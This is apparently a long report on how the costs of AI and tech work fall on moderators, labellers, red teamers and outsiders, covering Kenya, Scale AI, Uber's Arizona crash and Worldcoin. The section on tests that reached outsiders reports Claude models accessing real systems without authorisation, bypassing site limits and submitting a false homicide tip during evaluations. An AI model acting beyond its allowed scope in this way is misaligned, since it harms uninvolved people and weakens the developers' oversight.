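The desire for jobs is genuine, since many young Kenyans cannot find formal work and a labelling job that pays little may still be the best one available. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, argued that the Employment Act should also recognise people who work remotely for outsourcing firms. He said the old law assumed a physical workplace and that updating it would open up more jobs. Remote workers would gain from being legally recognised as employees, even if they lost the right to sue the client.

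Making the outsourcing firm responsible also helps workers in one way, because the firm couldn't escape a claim by saying that somebody else was the real beneficiary. But outsourcing firms are much poorer than their clients. Sama's moderation contract with Meta was worth $3.9 million in 2022, according to internal documents that TIME reviewed, so even a modest award to 185 people could have exceeded the whole year's payment. A client that cannot be sued also has little reason to pay for counsellors or accept slower targets.

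Workers fought the bill. Moderators had already begun to organise in 2023, when more than 150 people who had moderated for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. In August 2025 Naftali Wambalo, a moderators' representative, and Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, spoke against the bill together, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. The Kenya Union of Gig Workers wanted three clauses changed, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. A month later tech workers asked the High Court to declare the Senate's approval of the bill unconstitutional, according to Nderi's *Kenya* (2025). Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, says the public had no proper chance to comment.

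Parliament still approved the changes in August 2026, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). A Kenyan bill then needs the president's signature, and the president had publicly promised it to Sama. James Oyange, a former moderator, told Otieno and colleagues that the government had left workers to fend for themselves. The moderators had won in court, but the companies' promise of jobs counted for more in Parliament.

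### From Sama to Majorel to Ghana

When Sama stopped moderating in 2023, Meta first chose to give the work to Majorel's office in the same city. Meta said it needed a new contractor because Sama had quit, and that is enough to explain the choice. Neither cheaper labour nor an escape from Kenyan courts explains it, since wages at Majorel were similar and Kenyan law applied there too.

The claim that Majorel refused to hire workers from Sama is more revealing, if true. A new contractor would normally want people who already know Facebook's rules and speak the right languages. Rejecting them would mean paying to train replacements, and the obvious benefit would be a workforce that had not yet organised. The companies would have been avoiding particular workers while staying in the same country. The court has not yet decided whether this happened.

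After the court blocked the transfer, the work went to Accra, Ghana, without an announcement from Meta. In 2025 journalists found about 150 moderators working there for Majorel, which is owned by the French outsourcing company Teleperformance. Some described depression, insomnia and drug use, and one had attempted suicide. Teleperformance said it employed mental health professionals and offered good support. Basic pay started at about £64 a month before bonuses, well below what Sama had paid in Nairobi.

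Ghana was therefore cheaper as well as quieter, like site C in the invented table of costs. Language does not explain the choice, because some of the moderators had moved to Accra from East Africa, and a company that wanted to be near East African speakers would have stayed in Nairobi. The timing also suggests that the lawsuits influenced the choice, since Kenya had been cheap enough for Meta until 2023.

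The sums make this explanation plausible. The Kenyan claimants are asking for $1.6 billion, about 400 times the value of Meta's 2022 contract. They may get far less, or nothing, but a one-in-400 chance of losing the full amount would cost Meta as much on average as the entire contract. Leaving could not cancel the moderators' existing claims, but it could prevent new ones, and it removed the office that had given Kenyan judges a reason to hear the Ethiopian case.

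Mutemi believes other governments learned from Meta's departure that "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move." SOMO thinks Kenya's experience will deter workers and officials in Ghana. It has not deterred everyone. Within two years, Ghanaian lawyers and Foxglove were preparing claims against the companies there.

Meta also cut moderation in places that are not politically weak. In 2025 it ended a contract in Barcelona, and about 2,000 people working for the Canadian firm Telus lost their jobs. Meta had recently relaxed its rules on what users could post, so it may have needed fewer moderators. But the Barcelona workers had also been fighting in court over psychological harm, so this is not a clean comparison with Kenya. Their unions negotiated severance pay before they left. Spain and Kenya differed more clearly in what workers received when the work ended than in whether Meta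 kept the work there.

### Smart glasses and 1,108 redundancies

Sama continued to label data for Meta after it stopped moderating content. Some of the material came from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which can film what the wearer sees. In March 2026, press reports revealed that workers in Nairobi had to view footage of people using the toilet or having sex. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to Hapa Kenya.

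On 16 April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried and failed to keep Meta's work. Most of the jobs depended on Meta, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The Oversight Lab said the workers had six days' notice. Sama promised counselling and help finding new jobs.

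Sama attributed the loss to changes in its client's programmes. Hapa Kenya reports speculation that Meta was retreating from the dispute over the glasses. Both explanations could be true, since a scandal can lead a client to change a programme. Meta had a strong commercial reason to act, because buyers of the glasses were learning that strangers might be watching them undress.

If the glasses were the cause, it is unclear whether this counts as displacement by resistance. The workers and The Oversight Lab had made the problem public, and a regulator's investigation is one form of resistance. But the scandal was mainly about the privacy of the people in the videos, many of them in rich countries. Meta might have been just as quick to drop a contractor in Texas whose staff had told reporters the same story. The workers could embarrass Meta because its customers were affected, and Facebook's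 moderators had lacked that leverage when only their own health was at stake.

It also matters who or what reviews the footage now. Tech-ish asked whether Meta was handing the work to software, another provider or another country. If software now does it, fewer people have to watch strangers in their bathrooms, and the harm to Kenya is unemployment. If another contractor's workers do it, Meta has moved the unpleasant work to them, as it did with moderation. The 1,108 redundancies are the same in both cases, so on their own they are poor evidence that the work moved to other people.

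Clients often change labelling firms for reasons that have nothing to do with workers. In June 2025 Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, a large American labelling company, and hired its founder. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI confirmed within days that it was phasing out its own work with Scale, which it had begun to do before Meta's investment. Neither a union nor a court caused Scale to lose that work. Clients can easily end a labelling contract because they own the instructions, the software and the data, and this puts labelling workers in a weak position in any country.

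### Sama's liquidation

In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets. The company blamed lawsuits in its letter, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Four years of litigation must have run up large legal fees and may have scared off customers.

But Sama had also lost the client whose work supported most of 1,108 jobs seven months earlier. A company explaining its failure to creditors may prefer to blame lawsuits rather than its dependence on one customer. Vota's title refers to this dependence. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, had inspected Sama's fire exits, but nobody had examined what would happen if a client left.

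The criticism that the moderators destroyed other Kenyans' jobs has some merit. Most of the 1,108 people who lost their jobs in April had not sued anyone and would probably have preferred to keep working. But the moderators' claims were about injuries they say they had already suffered. If courts dismissed such claims to protect employment, injured workers would go uncompensated so that other people could keep their jobs. A settlement in 2020 on the American terms would have cost Meta less than years of litigation.

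Sama's liquidation also makes the new bill look much worse for workers. If Sama has too little left to pay the moderators, only Meta can compensate them properly, and they can pursue Meta because Kenyan judges kept it in the case. Under the bill, workers in the same position could claim only against a company that no longer exists.

Kenyans still do this kind of work for other firms. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes members of the Data Labelers Association who train AI systems, moderate posts and write messages for sex chatbots. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that rates employers, found that workers' organisations in Kenya's digital sector were gaining strength even as Parliament considered the bill. Nairobi had not lost most of this business by then, so companies do not always leave when workers organise. Resistance seems to have driven away the clients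 that faced the most publicity, while cheap, educated labour kept others in Nairobi.

### The map of African data work

Evidence from Nairobi alone cannot establish whether the whole industry seeks out workers with little power to resist. In 2025 the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.io, a Swiss non-profit, tried to map the trade across Africa. They identified 17 outsourcing firms that drew on workers in 43 African countries and surveyed 81 workers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one of their maps shows data passing from 39 countries to subcontractors and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Most of the subcontractors are in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four are in Africa.

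This arrangement makes lawsuits harder because the worker, the employer and the client may each be in a different country. The moderators in Nairobi worked in an office there, which helped persuade judges that Meta was active in Kenya. Someone who labels images at home in Madagascar for a firm in Dubai has no such office. The Kenyan rulings may therefore help fewer people as more of the work becomes remote.

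Jessica Pidoux, who directs PersonalData.io, says that firms go to countries such as Kenya, where "the government is a bit fragile" and the economy and politics are complicated. She thinks subcontractors can profit where the authorities enforce rights less strictly. But the courts in Nairobi repeatedly ruled against one of the world's largest companies. Kenya was in a weak position because its government badly wanted the jobs and knew they could go to other countries.

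The study can't show how common bad conditions are. It surveyed 81 people from a continent-wide workforce, an average of fewer than two for each of the 43 countries, and workers who answer a union's survey are probably more dissatisfied than average. Companies also conceal their contractors, so the map is bound to have gaps.

The map also can't show whether weak enforcement attracts firms to Africa, because it leaves out the places they rejected. It also leaves out India and the Philippines, where much data work is done.

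### Expert labelling

The fastest-growing part of the labelling business has shifted towards educated people in rich countries. As AI systems improved, developers needed fewer workers to tell cats from dogs and more who could spot a mistake in a contract or a proof. They now pay lawyers, doctors, programmers and scientists to write difficult problems and grade the answers. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits them, said in late 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

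AI companies hire American lawyers for expert labelling, and lawyers are unusually well equipped to sue, so the companies don't simply send all human work to the people least able to resist. Skill explains the location of expert labelling better than wages or politics do. It also explains part of what happened in Nairobi, where Facebook found people who spoke the African languages it needed.

But well-paid expert work carries less of the burden. Writing hard physics questions may be tedious, but it does not usually cause PTSD. There are exceptions, such as red teamers in rich countries who spend their days provoking AI systems into producing disturbing text. The growth of expert jobs would count more strongly against the idea that the burdens fall on the people least able to resist them if the same experts were also taking over the moderation of videos of beheadings and child abuse.

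Working in a rich country does not guarantee much bargaining power either. Mercor ended a project called Musen and invited its contractors to join another, Nova, at $16 an hour. One contractor who worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour". Others had earned up to $60 an hour on earlier projects. The contractor said that people had wanted to boycott the new project but could not afford to lose the income. The contractors were dispersed, worked on short contracts and competed with thousands of other applicants, so Mercor could cut their pay without moving the work elsewhere.

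## Red teamers and others who bear the cost of testing AI

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave badly so that its developer can fix the faults before anyone else finds them. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, and computer security experts later adopted it for attempts to break into a system. AI red teamers also try to get chatbots to produce racist abuse, encourage suicide or help with crimes. Like the moderators in Nairobi, they deal with disturbing material so that other people won't have to.

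Researchers know much less about red teamers than about moderators. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) found few if any studies of the practice itself and noted that non-disclosure agreements often hide it from outsiders.

### Who does the work

Large technology companies have permanent red teams, whose members have the security of full employment. But Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that these employees may be unable to turn down an assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from complaining in public. They also wonder whether companies rely unfairly on their minority employees to make the testing more diverse.

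Companies also bring in outside experts. OpenAI asked more than 50 to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Such experts sometimes receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of a company's models instead of money. They can presumably say no, since most have other work.

Outsourced red teamers are in a weaker position than employees. The American AI company Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained people through online job platforms for an early project and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Gillespie and colleagues see a growing effort to shift red teaming from employees to outside suppliers, often overseas, which makes the workers harder to trace and protect. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) add that many red teamers work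 from project to project and so get no mental health care through an employer.

Some red teamers are volunteers. In 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make leading chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The organisers made the task easy enough for beginners, including children.

None of these three papers reports red teamers' wages or how many work in each country. Some figures for related work come from a lawsuit that Steve McKinney, a Californian, filed in December 2024 against the labelling company Scale AI, where he had worked for the Outlier division. He said the company had advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when a task ran over its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The tasks included drafting answers to questions about self-harm and violence, and he said there was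 too little time to do this properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). These are one side's allegations. The advertised rate was many times what labellers in Nairobi took home.

Without figures by country, we can't tell whether companies choose red teamers for their inability to resist. A shift to overseas suppliers could also be a way to save money. None of the three papers describes a company moving a red-teaming contract out of a country after workers complained, which was the most telling kind of evidence in the Kenyan case. Much of the work also requires specialist skills, such as computer security, so companies may place it where those skills are available, as with expert labelling.

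### Playing the villain

Unlike content moderators, red teamers help create the material they review. To find out whether a chatbot would assist a sex trafficker, a tester imagines being one, works out what such a person would want from the chatbot, and reads the replies to judge how harmful they are. Some testers first study extremist groups to learn how their members talk. Testers may also play vulnerable users, for example by pretending to have a history of eating disorders and asking for dieting advice.

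Testers do this repeatedly, and they succeed when the chatbot produces something awful. One told the Boston Globe that "the more sinister your imagination, the better your work." People who are good at the job may wonder what that says about them. Psychologists call the distress of doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code *moral injury*. Gillespie and colleagues think red teamers are at risk of it even though they break the rules for a good purpose. The researchers compare red teamers to undercover police officers, who sometimes lose their sense of who they are.

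### Soldiers, actors and a virtual pupil

There is little direct evidence. Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay without doing their own study, and Zhang and colleagues wrote a workshop proposal. Pendse and colleagues rely on an earlier interview study, in which red teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. One participant described the job as "scarring their brain for money".

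Interviews like these show that some red teamers suffer, but not how many. However, when Anthropic measured its testers' well-being in an early project, it found that on the whole they felt positive about the task. The company had consulted trust and safety professionals about how to protect them, which may have helped. The results may also have been more positive because people who hated the work stopped doing it.

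Pendse and colleagues fill the gap with evidence from other occupations. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have high rates of depression and anxiety. Actors who played patients with depression or cancer in medical training began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. In all these cases, taking part seems to cause harm beyond that of watching.

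Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as evidence that red teamers can be distressed by what they type to a computer program, even though they haven't killed anyone, as the veterans had. Participants had to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only by text were also stressed, though less than those who could see and hear her.

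This shows that hurting an imaginary person can be upsetting, but stress during an experiment isn't a lasting illness, and most chatbot testing resembles the milder text version. The comparison with moderators is more convincing because the material is similar. Moderators who see disturbing content more often are more distressed, and doctors diagnosed PTSD in the Nairobi claimants. Red teamers who handle the same subjects every day probably face a similar risk. The claim that playing the part makes things worse is plausible but much less certain. Researchers could test it by comparing people who write the prompts with people who only grade the replies.

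### The contractors' suit against Scale AI

On 17 January 2025, a month after McKinney sued over pay, other contractors filed a class action over psychological harm, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, in the federal court for northern California. The defendants were Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*, reports that the contractors accused the companies of negligence and of failing to tell workers accurately how disturbing the material would be. Motaung had made much the same complaint about Facebook's moderation work in Nairobi.

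The court was still considering the suit when National Law Review discussed the claims in 2025, so they are allegations rather than findings. The suit does show that this kind of work can lead workers to resist in the United States as well as in Kenya.

The plaintiffs worked as independent contractors. American workplace safety law mainly protects employees, which is one reason McKinney's suit argued that Scale had misclassified its workers. Contracts can also weaken workers' position by requiring them to settle disputes through arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator takes the place of a judge and jury. Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms* reports that a former TikTok moderator sued over the emotional harm of viewing material that included child pornography. A federal judge in San Francisco held her to the arbitration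 agreement she had signed with her employer, the outsourcing firm Telus.

Facebook's American moderators won their settlement by suing together in open court. A company has far less to fear from workers who must bring their claims privately and one at a time. In the calculation based on Hamilton's work, an arbitration clause lowers the expected cost of resistance without the company having to move the work. Companies can therefore employ people in California, which has strong courts, and still make it difficult for them to use those courts.

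### What might protect red teamers

Organisers of red teaming already take some simple precautions. They warn testers about the subject matter, let them choose topics or drop out, encourage breaks and track their mood. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the precautions that the organiser decides to offer.

Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing more from other professions. Actors have routines for *de-roling*, or leaving a character behind after a performance. A red teamer could similarly use a separate username and computer profile for the work, then talk it over with colleagues. Managers could vary the assignments and tell testers which safety features resulted from their findings. Employers could pay former red teamers to support current ones, as some workplaces already do with peer counsellors.

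Their most ambitious idea is an organisation like SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors, which negotiates with many employers at once. Its members can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,500 or working enough days, even if they work many short jobs. A similar body for red teamers could bargain for paid recovery time. This is the only proposal that would give contractors more power to resist, since the others depend on the employer's goodwill.

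No study in these papers tested the measures on red teamers. The best evidence comes from a study of moderators, in which those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employer made mental health services available. People who used the services were not significantly less distressed than others. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek therapy, so this doesn't prove that therapy is useless. Moderators also told researchers they worried about counsellors reporting to their employer, or about traumatising the counsellor.

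The organisers of the DEF CON event had therapists on call. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it. Confidentiality agreements make the problem worse if testers believe they can't discuss their work with anyone. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may cover the faults a tester finds but not how the tester felt about finding them. If so, a company could easily confirm this in writing.

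Some of the moderators' methods won't transfer to AI testing. Moderators reduce the impact of a video by shrinking it or turning off the sound, but a tester examining a voice assistant has to listen to its output.

### Handing the job to software

Developers increasingly use AI models to test other AI models. This should spare people some of the worst conversations, but Gillespie and colleagues fear that it will make the remaining human testers easier to overlook. Pendse and colleagues add that people may be left with whatever the software handles badly, which could be the strangest and most disturbing material. Neither paper measures how much disturbing material people see before and after automation.

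Both the hope and the fear could be right. Suppose ten testers hold 1,000 conversations a week with a chatbot, and 100 of these become very disturbing, so each tester has ten. The company then automates 800 of the conversations and keeps two testers for the other 200.

| What the software takes over | Bad conversations left for people | Bad conversations per tester |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 |
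| 800 conversations, none of them bad | 100 | 50 |
| 800 conversations, 90 of them bad | 10 | 5 |

In the second row, automation spares eight people the job but makes it five times worse for the two who remain. A company that reports only how much of its testing it has automated leaves out how bad the work is for the people still doing it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for tests in which Anthropic's model Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and had Claude itself review 9.2 million of them. No human team could have read that many records, so the software was mostly doing new work rather than relieving people of existing work.

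### Languages that testers pass over

People can also bear a burden because nobody tests a system where they live or in the language they speak. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that international safety testing concentrates on what the most powerful models can do, such as deceiving their users or helping to build biological weapons, and much less on what happens when a bank, a clinic or a welfare office starts using one. A model can pass all the usual safety tests and still fail in a language the testers left out.

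Orembo cites a preliminary report in which a United Nations scientific panel on AI described translation systems that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A patient who gets mistranslated instructions in a neglected language is in danger, and a test in English would not reveal the error. Field tests of clinical AI in Kenya and Rwanda are one way to catch such errors before they hurt many people.

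The harm an AI system does also depends on the institutions around it. Suppose the same software wrongly stops a family's welfare payments in two countries. In one, the family can appeal, a regulator can demand the records, and a newspaper may report the story. In the other, none of these checks works, so the error lasts. The software is equally accurate in both countries, so a test of the software alone would give it the same safety rating.

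Orembo is making a political case and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, so the article is better evidence of how the problem works than of how common it is. It also shows that African countries are in different positions. Kenya takes part in an international network of government AI safety institutes and has set up a scheme for supervising new AI applications, although Orembo thinks it still lacks the technical capacity to test imported models properly.

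This burden only loosely fits the idea that risks follow the path of least resistance. A company that puts a landfill in a poor county has to choose the county, but a developer can neglect a language without ever thinking about its speakers. In this respect, the speakers resemble the Indian patients with rare diseases whom drug trials passed over. Small markets may explain the neglect as well as political weakness does, because testing costs money and developers have little reason to spend it on people who cannot pay much for a chatbot.

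Comparing languages could help separate the explanations. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, while Icelandic has fewer than half a million. If developers test Icelandic more thoroughly, something other than the number of speakers must explain the difference. But Icelanders are both richer and better represented, so researchers would also need to check whether testing improves when a government starts to demand it and incomes stay the same.

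Better coverage would also place a burden on testers. To test a model in Hausa, for example, a Hausa speaker would have to play an abuser or extremist and read the replies. Gillespie and colleagues note that asking marginalised people to describe their own mistreatment for a test can itself become exploitative. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would pool scarce experts. It could also let African testers work for an employer accountable to African governments, rather than only on contracts with foreign companies.

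### Tests that reached outsiders

In 2026, AI tests affected people who had no connection with AI development. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the simulation connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents and later a fourth, and it notified everyone affected.

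In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did with models at the time. The model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

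On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted forms it should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

One of them involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on web pages when it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to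 CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In a statement, they reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". If the tip had reached detectives, it might have wasted their time and given a family false hope.

There is no sign that anyone chose these outsiders for their weakness. Anthropic said it had selected the web pages in the Philadelphia case at random. In the July incidents, the company believed that no outsiders were involved. The British testers accepted some risk to outsiders when they allowed internet access, but they did not pick a particular victim. US government agencies are also very powerful organisations.

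Poor security may still have affected which organisations were harmed. An AI model that strays onto the internet can get further into a badly protected system, and small organisations with little money often have poor security. They may also be less able to investigate or sue. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

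Those affected couldn't refuse the tests because they didn't know about them until afterwards. Their power affected only what happened next. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The moderators in Nairobi spent years in court without getting comparable changes from Meta.

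Cutting off the web protects outsiders during tests, but it could shift some of the risk to when customers use the model. Because imitation websites differ from real ones, a model may behave well on the imitations and then make its first serious mistakes while working for a customer. Another police department could then receive a false tip, and neither the department nor the customer would have agreed to take part in a test.

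## Early releases under weak rules: self-driving cars in Arizona and iris scans in Kenya

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Like the Philadelphia police, she had never agreed to take part in a test. But an AI model had reached the police website by chance, while Uber had chosen Arizona after California took the company's cars off the road.

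### From San Francisco to Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, each with an employee at the wheel who could take over. California required a permit for such tests. Uber refused to apply for one, although about twenty other companies had, according to The Drive. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because someone had to watch them constantly, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. The state disagreed and revoked the registrations of all 16 cars about a week into the tests.

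Uber's self-driving cars left for Arizona the next day (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had promised to welcome them "with open arms and wide open roads".

This is an unusually clear case of displacement, because wages and roads in the two states did not change that week and Uber was using the same cars. The permit can't have been very expensive, since many competitors had one and Uber obtained one three months later. Uber may have been more concerned about publicity, because permit holders had to report their crashes and how often the self-driving system switched off or a driver had to take over. Arizona had other attractions, including a research partnership that Uber set up with the University of Arizona in 2015 (Fortune, 2016). Those were reasons to test in Arizona at some point, but they do not explain why the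 cars went there the day after California banned them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later compared the two states' rules. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and covers tests with a driver in the car.

| | California | Arizona |
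|---|---|---|
| Before testing | The company needs a permit, and officials can ask for more information | No application |
| Earlier tests | The company must first test in controlled conditions | No requirement |
| The driver | Must have special training and must control or actively monitor the car | Must obey the ordinary traffic laws |
| Reports | Crashes, and a yearly count of disengagements | None specific to self-driving cars |

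Ducey had opened Arizona's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in 2015. He issued a new order 17 days before Herzberg's death, but it added conditions only for cars with nobody inside.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Herzberg was crossing the road at about ten at night, away from a crosswalk. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, the speed limit. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

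The software then predicted her path based on how it classified her. It first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, including to unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, even though the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

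The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms were common and the driver might take over. If braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe.

A short calculation shows how much time the car had wasted. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

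where v is its speed and a is how quickly it slows down. At 45 miles an hour, v is about 20 metres per second. Uber's limit on braking was 0.71 times the force of gravity, or about 7 metres per second squared. The car therefore needed about 29 metres, or 95 feet, once the brakes were fully on. It could easily have stopped if the software had understood the situation soon after detecting Herzberg. With 1.2 seconds left it was only about 75 feet away.

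The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during tests to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

That left the driver to stop the car, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The company had a camera pointing at every driver but seldom checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones.

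The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have influenced. Uber had sent its cars along that route about 50,000 times, so it had many chances to learn that people crossed outside crosswalks.

### Residents and regulators

Residents of Tempe had little chance to object to Uber's tests. Companies did not have to apply to run them, so there was no hearing to attend or permit to challenge. In Michigan, by contrast, residents had 45 days to comment on a waste site. Nothing suggests that Uber chose Tempe, a university city, because its residents were unusually poor or unable to organise.

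Arizona's voters re-elected Ducey in November 2018, eight months after Herzberg's death. Perhaps most of them thought the new industry was worth the risk, or did not think about it much. But they did not share the risk equally, because people on foot had no car body to protect them. Pedestrians were also a small minority. On the stretch of road where Herzberg died, the city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day, compared with about 16,800 northbound vehicles.

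The weakness was therefore mainly in Arizona's regulation, which the state had chosen to keep light. Arizona had the money and expertise to examine test plans, but it did not ask for any because it wanted to attract companies. Kenya's government made a similar choice when it offered to shield the clients of outsourcing firms from lawsuits.

It is less certain that California's rules would have saved Herzberg. They required a trained driver but not a second person in the car, and Uber's driver had completed at least three weeks of training. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether any state's rules worked. Critics say that counting disengagements encourages companies to let a car keep driving itself in doubtful situations. The main advantage of a permit is that an official can ask awkward questions before testing starts, such as who checks the camera recordings.

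Uber suspended its tests everywhere the day after the crash, and a week later Ducey banned it from testing in Arizona. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two people in each car. In a simulation of the crash, its new software began braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact. Pennsylvania, which had no guidance for such tests before the crash, wrote some with Uber's failures in mind.

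In November 2019, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still letting every other company test as Uber had. Prosecutors decided that year not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Arizona's rules are still looser than California's. In 2021 Arizona's legislature wrote the governor's approach into law. A company that wants to run cars with nobody inside must file a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that its cars meet the state's conditions, but it does not need a testing permit. California still requires permits for both testing and public service. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Federal regulators have partly closed the gap by requiring companies nationwide to report crashes since 2021.

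California has stricter rules than Arizona, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries passengers in driverless cars in both states. Permits did not prevent every accident. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica. The student reported minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

### Twenty dollars for an iris

World, called Worldcoin until 2024, aims to give everyone a way to prove online that they are human, not an AI system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, in 2019. Its main device, the Orb, is a metallic sphere that photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a long number. If the number is new, the person receives a digital credential and some of the project's cryptocurrency, as Time's *The Orb Will See You Now* describes.

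The company needed pictures of many eyes to make the Orb reliable. The table shows where it looked for them and where it stopped. The early locations come from Fortune (2021) and BuzzFeed News, and some of the later ones come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), *Worldcoin’s eye-scanning orb is no longer available in France, India, and Brazil*.

| Date | Started or expanded | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pilot in Chile, Kenya, Indonesia, Sudan, France and elsewhere, reaching 17 countries by December | |
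| By spring 2022 | | France, Ghana, Zimbabwe |
| July 2023 | Public launch, with plans for 35 cities in 20 countries | |
| August 2023 | | Kenya |
| December 2023 | | France (again), India, Brazil |
| March 2024 | | Spain |
| Spring 2025 | United States | Indonesia |
| Mid-2025 | Taiwan, and more Orbs in Thailand | |

In the pilot, people who let the Orb scan them got a voucher for $20 worth of a currency that did not yet exist. The local recruiters, called Orb operators, usually earned $3 for each person. They could lose their Orb if they signed up fewer than 500 people a week for two weeks in a row. One operator said a company representative had advised them to "just tell people it's free money", although the company's written guidelines told operators not to call the currency a great investment.

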